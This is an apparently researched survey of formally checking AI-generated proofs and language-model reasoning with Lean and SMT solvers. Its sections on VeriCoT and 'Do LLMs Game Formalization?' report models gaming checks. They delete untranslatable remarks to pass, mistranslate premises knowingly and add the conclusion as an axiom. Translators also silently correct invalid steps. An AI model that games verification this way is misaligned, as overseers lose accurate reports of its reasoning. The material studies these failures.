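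4. Run comparator. The user writes the intended statement in a trusted file, without a proof. Comparator builds the untrusted project in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file.

The fourth step is necessary because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, which could change how Lean reads the theorem or tamper with the computer. The current Lean Language Reference recommends always using comparator to check a proof that might be malicious.

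Comparator is only as reliable as the checkers it runs. The July bug could get past comparator when it ran only the official kernel, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Users also have to trust comparator itself, the sandbox and the statement in the trusted file.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) notes that there was no conventional paper, only Lean code and a four-page note. The code had 17 million lines.

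Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published results the same day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. These were the results from the checkers that evening:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | accepted | not given |
| lean4lean, file by file | accepted | not given |
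| nanoda, exported proof | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, exported proof | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | declined | not given |
| Official kernel, exported proof | still running | |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types, not because they had found an error. lean4lean stopped at its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

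The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Their statement applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such announcements:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in mathlib, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
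3. The code proves that statement. Comparator and con-leche each compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, too long for a person to read, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. According to Sutherland, con-leche takes about two minutes to build and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check the proof.

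## Checking the reasoning of language models step by step

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean when the checkers received it. Language models give most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, for example when they argue that somebody qualifies for a tax exemption. Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer a chain of thought. Several systems now check such reasoning in three stages:

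1. Split the text into steps.
2. Have a language model translate each step, and the premises it relies on, into formulas.
3. Ask a solver whether the step follows from the premises.

Each step then becomes a sequent Γ ⇒ C, where Γ contains the premises and C is the conclusion. The solver, often the SMT solver Z3, searches for an interpretation that makes Γ true and C false. If there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the step follows. A second query tests whether Γ and C can be true together. If they can't, the premises contradict the step. If both queries have solutions, the premises leave the step open.

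### An unstated premise

Here is an argument that most readers would accept:

1. Every book on loan has a due date.
2. Ann borrowed this book on Monday.
3. So this book has a due date.

Write B(x) for "Ann borrowed x on Monday". The last step becomes the sequent

∀x (L(x)→D(x)), B(a) ⇒ D(a),

which is not valid. It fails if B(a) is true while L(a) and D(a) are false, because nothing in the premises connects borrowing a book with its being on loan. A human reader supplies the connection without noticing. If we add the premise ∀x (B(x)→L(x)), the sequent has a short proof.

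However, the solver will accept the step even if the new premise is false, as it would be if Ann returned the book on Tuesday. A useful checker therefore has to find missing premises, and somebody has to judge whether they are true.

### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that looks for these premises itself. It keeps a growing list of established statements and treats each step as follows:

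1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. It reuses existing predicates where possible and declares new ones if it has to. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT reports the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
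4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the list. If the remaining ones are enough to entail the step, they join the list with it. If not, VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded.

In one example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
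|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | nobody's age exceeds the current year minus the year of birth | common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies | none | |

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". This is a mistake, because the added premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and an age of 10 is consistent with both statements. The step would instead be ungrounded. A contradiction would also require a premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age.

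The most common failure in their tests was an ungrounded step. In one puzzle about animals, the model added that "no other eating relationships exist" beyond the mouse eating the tiger. The puzzle doesn't support this, and it states that the rabbit eats the dog. The final answer was still right because it didn't depend on the extra claim. A biomedical answer about channels in cell membranes contained a contradiction. The model had accepted that the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that they pass large drug molecules, which weigh more.

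Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both the reasoning and the translation. They tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (puzzles with explicit facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). The figures below for failing chains are derived from the published figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers among failing chains |
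|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ, a pass makes little difference to how likely the answer is to be right, and with only about 86 passing chains, that difference could be due to chance. A failure is weak evidence of a wrong answer on both BioASQ and SARA, since about four in five failing chains still reach the right answer. All these percentages concern final answers, so they don't measure how often VeriCoT judges a step correctly.

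The three baselines passed even fewer chains, at most 14.8% on ProofWriter, 5.9% on BioASQ and 6.8% on SARA. One of them, VeriCoT without the search for missing premises, passed 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Ordinary reasoning evidently leaves much unstated, even in puzzles that list all their rules.

A second language model can judge whether the added premises are acceptable. It approved between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. However, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that a model in this role catches obvious fabrications but misses subtle changes to premises.

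Feng and colleagues also showed the model its errors and asked it to revise. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the share of correct answers hardly changed, and on ProofWriter it fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. So the revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. In one tax case, VeriCoT could not translate a remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the model fixed the problem by deleting the remark.

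### LogicTrack

VeriCoT waits for the complete answer before it checks anything, so one early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to divide every step into the context it uses, any background knowledge it assumes, and a conclusion. LogicTrack then gives the step a score:

score = λF + (1−λ)V.

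F is 1 if the premises come from the problem or from acceptable common knowledge, don't contradict each other and don't assume the claim in question. Otherwise it is 0. V is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing, and a fixed value in between if the solver reaches no decision. The constant λ sets the balance between F and V. If the score of the step or the average score so far is too low, LogicTrack sends the model a description of the error and has it rewrite the step.

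Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, with a plain chain of thought as the main baseline. LogicTrack improved 133 of 168 results. But two of the three measures depend on how many steps pass the solver, which is what LogicTrack selects for, and those two account for 104 of the 133 improvements. The share of correct answers rose in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine. These four combinations show the range:

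| Model and dataset | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, LogicTrack | Unverified steps, plain | Unverified steps, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ProofWriter | 54.3% | 79.9% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SARA | 52.9% | 63.6% | 39.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, LogiQA | 61.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 77.9% | 77.2% | 55.0% | 68.4% |

LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short texts. There, GPT-4o mini wrote far more steps that passed and got fewer answers right.

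Hu and colleagues also ran LogicTrack on SARA using only F, one half of the score. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 11.0 for Llama, compared with 12.9 and 10.7 for the full score. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore doesn't require testing whether each conclusion follows. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, which a plain chain of thought doesn't get.

### Locating flaws with a theorem prover

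Language models can reach right answers through bad reasoning, and Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system called MATP to measure how often this happens. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion into formal logic together, so that it uses the same predicates throughout. The prover Vampire then labels each step true if the premises entail it, false if they contradict it, and unknown otherwise. MATP then collects the true steps and uses Vampire to check whether they are enough to settle the question.

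Checking each step distinguishes sound arguments from those that reach the right answer by luck. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both answered one ProofWriter puzzle correctly, but two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's steps had no support, another contradicted the premises, and its true steps together did not establish the answer.

Zheng and colleagues collected 10,830 chains by giving 1,083 problems to each of ten models. To test the step labels, they had people label the steps in 600 chains. The scores below are macro F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three labels equal weight. The baselines are two language models prompted to label the steps directly.

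| Dataset | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

The two baselines often confused "false" with "unknown". Both are now old models, so the gap may be smaller with current ones. In another test, Zheng and colleagues damaged correct chains by inserting false steps, removing necessary ones, or both. MATP classified 99% of the 200 chains correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o.

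If Vampire's verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the known answer, MATP translates the problem again, up to a fixed limit. This isn't possible in ordinary use, when the answer is unknown. Even with these retries, the verdict matched the known answer only 70.9% of the time on FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to everyday English. MATP also tests each step against the original premises and ignores the reason the model gave, so a true statement passes even if the model inferred it badly.

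False alarms are especially harmful when the reasoning is a student's. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating them into Lean. The system rarely accepted a faulty proof, but it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

### Training on verified steps

A solver's verdicts can also help train models. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on reasoning written by Claude. The model solved 51.1% of the ProofWriter problems when they used only chains of reasoning that had passed VeriCoT, and 47.3% when they picked chains at random. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect from including solver checks in the reasoning itself. A model trained this way gave 32.8% more correct answers on logic problems than one trained on prose alone.

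Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 6,000 examples that include mistakes. Each example contains a step that LogicTrack rejected, a marker for going back, and the corrected step. Without a solver, the trained model got 68.1% of answers right on average, compared with 56.8% for the untrained model with LogicTrack. However, its steps passed the solver less often, so the two measures again diverged.

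In reinforcement learning, a model usually earns a reward for a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, reward the proof as well. In their system, PROOF-R1, each step has to name the statements it depends on, its conclusion and the logical rule it applies. The reward for a step depends on how far it gets:

| Result of the check | Reward |
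|---|---|
| The step is malformed | 0 |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the statements named | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the rule is wrong or the step makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

For example, suppose that all managers have access and Alex is not a manager. A model that concludes Alex has no access gets 0.1, since Alex may have access for another reason. Later steps can't rely on a conclusion that failed the check. PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through its dependencies and gives credit for a correct answer only to the steps that contributed to it.

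Zhang and colleagues trained models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. The table compares two of these models with their untrained versions and with versions trained to imitate example solutions.

| Model and training | Correct answers | Steps that follow | Steps that fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 46.3% | 50.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 44.7% | 46.2% | 9.6% |
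| Llama 3.1 8B, PROOF-R1 | 54.0% | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, untrained | 71.8% | 82.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, imitation | 74.4% | 83.0% | 57.2% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, PROOF-R1 | 89.3% | 95.0% | 87.3% |

PROOF-R1 helped both models, but almost half of Llama's steps still didn't follow logically. The improvement also carried over to other problems, as another model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter without being trained on that dataset.

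### What the soundness theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every step behind an answer passes the solver's check, the premises entail the answer. The proof is a chain of cuts, with each verified step serving as a lemma for later ones. They list four assumptions:

- The formulas are faithful to the English text.
- The premises are consistent.
- Each step depends only on premises and earlier steps, so the argument never goes in a circle.
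- The parser, the solver and the rule checker work correctly.

PROOF-R1 avoids much of the difficulty in the first condition because its problems state the premises in formal logic as well as in English, but a model that reads a contract or a medical record has no such formulas to start from. The second condition matters because contradictory premises entail every answer, so the theorem would still hold but would be uninformative. The program can enforce the third condition.

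### Sequent-Prover

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to do the translation themselves. Despite the title, the models write SMT-LIB programs rather than derivations in LK. They run each program in Z3, read the result or error message, and revise the program until they give an answer.

Such a program shows that a claim follows only if Z3 finds the premises satisfiable and finds the premises together with the negated claim unsatisfiable. The first test rules out contradictory premises.

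The training data came from a teacher model that used Z3 in the same way. Ganguly and colleagues first trained the models to imitate its successful attempts. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer was right and at least one program ran, had non-trivial content and reflected the problem text. A second round trained the models to prefer these attempts over ones with wrong answers or weak formal support.

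The main test had 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct per attempt, before | Correct per attempt, after | All four correct, before | All four correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% | 97.7% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Before training, the smallest model could already solve 97.0% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, so training mainly made it more consistent. Its calls to the solver fell from 4.1 to 2.5 per attempt, and the share of calls that ended in an error fell from 41% to 19%. The untrained models had the same access to Z3, so the table shows the effect of training, not of having a solver.

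Scores were lower on held-out problems. On 180 of them from six benchmarks, the share that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in all four attempts rose from 39.5% to 74.3%. On five hard benchmarks, it reached 43.9%, compared with 12.6% for a version trained only on the teacher's final answers, so the examples of solver use clearly helped. Filtering out trivial or irrelevant programs helped much less. Before the second round of training, the model scored 40.9% with the filters and 40.3% without them.

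The 37 benchmarks include TriviaQA and other tests of general knowledge. For such questions, the model itself has to write the relevant facts into the program. Z3 can then confirm that the answer follows from those facts, but it can't check whether they are true.

### Verdicts and proofs

VeriCoT and Sequent-Prover use Z3 to decide whether a step follows. Z3 has had soundness bugs, but neither system requires a proof that a smaller program could check.

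Zhang and colleagues tested whether Z3's verdicts are reliable on short steps of the kind that language models write. In 6,129 answers from their experiments, Z3 had found that 18,734 steps followed. Two other solvers, cvc5 and veriT, gave the same verdict on every one. Isabelle then searched for proofs without calling an SMT solver, and its kernel accepted a proof of every step. Many steps were identical, so this took only 2,574 different proofs. Z3's verdicts were therefore reliable on these simple queries. However, all four programs worked from the same parsed formulas, so a mistake in the translation would have affected all of them.

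### From the verdict to the answer

The user of such a system usually reads a sentence that a language model writes about the verdict and the proof, not the verdict or the proof itself. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the process into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result; a certificate covers only the decision.

A solver's verdict is easy to misreport because the solver often works on the negation of the claim, so "unsatisfiable" means that the claim follows. Huang and Deng gave five small open models already verified verdicts and asked for a plain report. Four always reported the verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. The models were much less reliable when the surrounding material contained misleading text. Warnings in the instructions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

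The model may repeat the verdict correctly and then draw the opposite conclusion, so checking only the repetition isn't enough. Huang and Deng recommend leaving the model out of this step. An ordinary program can turn "unsatisfiable" into "the property holds". This works for yes-or-no questions that the verdict settles, but if the user also wants a prose explanation, somebody still has to check it.

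### Which reasoning fits

The method suits arguments that apply stated rules to stated facts, as in logic puzzles, access policies and parts of tax law. Even there, Zheng and colleagues had to filter out sentences with words such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before translation.

Unlike the conclusions of deductive reasoning, conclusions that are each probable can't always be combined. In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket will probably lose, but one must win. A checker that dropped the word "probably" would accept the inference that all three lose. We could instead write the probabilities into the formulas. A solver can confirm, for example, that if two events each have a probability of at least 0.9, both happen with a probability of at least 0.8, but it can't check whether the 0.9 is correct.

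Causal steps have a similar problem. Suppose a model generates the argument that a library lent more books after it extended its opening hours, so the longer hours caused the increase. The step fails as it stands. It passes if the model adds the premise that nothing else could have caused the increase, but a critic would dispute that premise.

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the missing premise in an argument about values. "Fines fall hardest on poor borrowers, so the library should abolish them" needs a premise about when unequal burdens are acceptable. The solver can show which premise the argument needs, but it can't choose between rival premises. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) criticizes earlier solver-based systems for assuming that everybody would accept the same missing premises, even for common sense. It proposes a method that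 drops this assumption and combines a solver with probabilities.

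## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a Lean version that amounts to this:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement is false, though it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's type of natural numbers, ℕ, includes zero, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides of the equation are 0. A correct version also has to require a, b and c to be positive.

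Kernel bugs aside, nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, so this mistake would be noticed as soon as somebody tried. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author had stated the theorem only for n = 4, Lean would accept a proof, but that proof would cover only the case Fermat proved in the seventeenth century.

A formalization is faithful if it means what the original text means. No proof checker can test this, because a checker receives only a formal statement and a proof, and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Comparator also compares the theorem with a trusted file, but somebody has to write that file. A program that compared the original English with the Lean code would first have to translate one into the other, and it could mistranslate.

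### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. OpenAI said the models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard, who reviewed the collection in November, puts the share of papers with Lean code at around 45%, but later counts 290 such papers, which is 40%.

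For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. It seems to Buzzard that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations.

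For the other papers, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the written one. Buzzard says nobody has done this systematically, though he has no reason to expect failures. A sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

### How much a reader has to audit

A formal statement can be easy to check even when its proof is long. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), AI produced Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The statement of the theorem fits on one line and uses only basic definitions, so a reader who wants to know what Anthropic proved can ignore nearly all of the code.

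Other theorems rely on definitions that mathlib does not yet contain. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what mathlib provides.

The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

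He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a proof does not expose every mistake. If one entry on the list were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept it.

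### The theorem and the argument

Even if the formal theorem is the intended one, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof wrongly factorizes the polynomial as (x−1)(x+1)². The model used the correct factorization, (x+1)(x−1)², and returned a Lean proof that compiled. The claim is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

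This happens because the usual test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If the written proof contains an error, a model can still pass by finding a different proof. It can also replace a correct argument with a different correct one. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices that first changes to a more convenient basis, but the Lean version left out that step and used symmetry directly.

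This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, reuse its lemmas or judge its author, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. In an essay published by Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" because a certificate does not let readers convince themselves.

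### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). A solution blows up if it starts smooth but stops being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof with Lean code, which it described as formalizing the paper's results. In October, Bastounis and colleagues identified two places where the text and the code differ.

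Lemma 8.6 concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction v. F is given, φ is unknown, and both are functions of two periodic variables. The lemma bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F up to order r, where r is m+4 in the paper and m+5 in the Lean code.

Both numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k:

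1. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the wave for k has a size of at most a constant times (1+|k|)⁻ʳ.
2. Solving for φ means dividing by v·k, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1+|k|.
3. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of about |k|ᵐ.
4. The result is at most a constant times (1+|k|) to the power m+1−r.

In two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite if the power is below −2, so both the paper's choice, which gives −3, and the Lean code's, which gives −4, work. The Lean version is weaker because it requires one more derivative of F, but this doesn't affect the Lean proof, since F has derivatives of every order. The mismatch shows that Lean did not check this line of the paper, though the calculation supports the paper's bound.

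The other, larger difference is in a bound used to show that two solutions have the same velocity. The paper bounds the effect of their pressure difference near the edge of a ball of radius R, using one measure of their velocity difference. The Lean bound also uses the gradient of the velocity difference, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The Lean proof also replaces a theorem that the paper cites with a more elementary one.

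Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's theorem is false. They write that "the Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". Several claims are easy to confuse here:

| Claim | What supports or disputes it |
|---|---|
| The formal theorem has a proof | Lean has checked it |
| The formal theorem matches the paper's theorem | Bastounis and colleagues accept this |
| The Lean proof follows the paper's proof | Bastounis and colleagues give two counterexamples |
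| The paper's own proof is correct | Neither Lean nor Bastounis and colleagues settle this |

Hansen said the group was calling the written proof neither wrong nor correct, according to an article by Reed (2026) on the news site El-Balad.com. Nobody has reported an error in the Lean proof, although the article's headline mentions a "proof error". Mathematicians need to read only the theorem's statement and definitions to trust it, although Reed suggests they must read the machine-generated version line by line. They still have to read the paper before trusting it, and Circelli warns that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

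There is also a dispute about whether the theorem answers the question people cared about, which even a perfect translation of the theorem would not settle. OpenAI's proof adds an external force to the fluid, which the official statement of the prize problem allows. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

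### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation, which they summarize by saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is a textbook that takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and does the following:

1. It defines m as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
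2. It defines r as 1/(m+1).
3. It observes that (r+1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is school algebra, but the text makes sense only if m exists. For example, if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so m does not exist. A careless translation still compiles. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so m becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4. Lean has other conventions of this kind, such as defining 1/0 as 0.

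No program can always tell whether m exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. For this p, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that can tell whether any program halts on any given input cannot always decide this. By adding more alternating quantifiers ("for every … there is …") to the definition of m, Bastounis and colleagues make the question as hard as they like.

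The theorem is correct, but it depends on a demanding definition of a faithful translator. Such a translator must always either produce a faithful translation or report that none is possible, and it must refuse the textbook passage if m does not exist. A human translator could not always do this either, and would not need to, because they could write "such an n exists" as a separate formal claim and leave it unproved. The formal text would then have the same gap as the textbook, as faithfulness requires. The theorem therefore rules out a translator that detects every failed definition, but not one that preserves meaning. The practical warning about default values still holds, because they can hide a gap that the translation should have exposed.

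### Translators that correct mistakes

Systems that check a language model's reasoning exist to catch invalid steps. They fail at this if the translation repairs the step first. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens. They treat each step as a sequent to be translated. For example, "a, b and c are real numbers with a > b and b > c, so a > c" becomes

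a > b, b > c ⇒ a > c,

with a note that the variables stand for real numbers. If the text had concluded c > a instead, a faithful translator would have to produce the false sequent a > b, b > c ⇒ c > a. A translation can fail in three ways, even if Lean can read it:

| Failure | Original step | Formal sequent |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | valid | false |
| Silent correction | invalid | true |
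| Semantic drift | valid or invalid | true or false to match, but with a different meaning |

Cornish and colleagues built a test that detects the first two:

1. They took 12,784 steps from solutions to mathematics problems that experts had marked as free of errors.
2. A language model altered each step slightly to make it invalid.
3. Each translator turned the original and the altered step into Lean statements.
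4. An automated prover tried to prove or refute each statement, and Lean checked the result.

If the prover proves the translation of a step that was altered to make it invalid, the translator has almost certainly changed the meaning. This test needs no human translations for comparison. It assumes that the alterations do make the steps invalid, and three language models classified 97.8% of the altered steps as invalid. The test does not count a translation as a failure if the prover finds no proof, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound.

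One original step assumed 3ˣ = 5 and correctly gave 45 as the value of another expression. The altered step gave 51. A translator called Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the left side of the altered step's sequent is never true, and the wrong answer passed because such a sequent is valid whatever is on the right.

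All four translators trained specifically for Lean often corrected invalid steps. Goedel handled valid steps best of the four, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, because these systems learn to produce statements that have proofs. Four general-purpose models corrected fewer steps, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had lower overall failure rates than Goedel on every set. Newer models have since appeared, so the rates may be out of date.

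A good score would not show that the translation is faithful, because a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### Separating translation from proof

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could distort the translation to make the proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English. In one version of the test, the model had to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or report failure. A faithful translation of consistent premises allows at most one of these proofs.

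The study found no systematic gaming when one model did everything in a single pass. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the instructions hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. On the 203 problems from the FOLIO dataset, each model proved both directions for 7 to 11 problems, and excluding faulty problems left at most 4. Of 124 wrong answers, a language-model judge attributed 95 to causes other than an unfaithful translation.

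Fixing the translation first and having the model prove the theorem in a second stage made the answers less reliable, even though it is an obvious safeguard. The table shows how often a model was right when it answered "true" or "false" instead of "uncertain".

| Model and dataset | Single pass | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 93.8% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 98.2% | 90.9% |
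| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 96.7% | 82.8% |

In the second stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, although the instructions required the translation to stay unchanged. In 59 of the 105 cases the study analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this. Its unfaithful translations came in the first stage, before there was anything to compare them with.

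DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 handled one problem differently. Its premises give the place where somebody won and the place where an event was held, and its conclusion is that the person won at that event. The conclusion does not follow without a premise that connects the win to the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about where the person won as if it said that they won at the event, after writing in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain" and described the axiom as illegitimate.

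A short program can catch an added axiom by comparing the two stages, but catching the mistranslation requires someone who understands the English. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language-model judge did not flag the error. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only the kinds of unfaithfulness that the study could detect.

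### Two meanings of "false"

Even simple puzzles depend on conventions that a translation can lose. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) translated 187 questions about facts and rules into Lean. Lean's results matched the benchmark's answers on 99.0% of the 105 questions whose statements followed from the premises. Over all 187 questions, they matched on 71.7%, which implies a match on only 30 of the other 82 (36.6%).

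The likely cause is that the benchmark and Lean differ in what counts as false. The benchmark's rule engine derives everything it can and labels the rest "false", which is called the closed-world assumption. In Lean, showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its negation. Suppose the only premise is that book a is on loan, L(a), and the question is whether book b is on loan, L(b). The answer is no under the closed-world assumption, but in Lean neither L(b) nor ¬L(b) follows from L(a).

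A translator could remove the mismatch by adding the premise that a is the only book on loan. Such a premise would be faithful to a library's complete loan register, but not to a list of a drug's known side effects, where an effect may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

### Remedies

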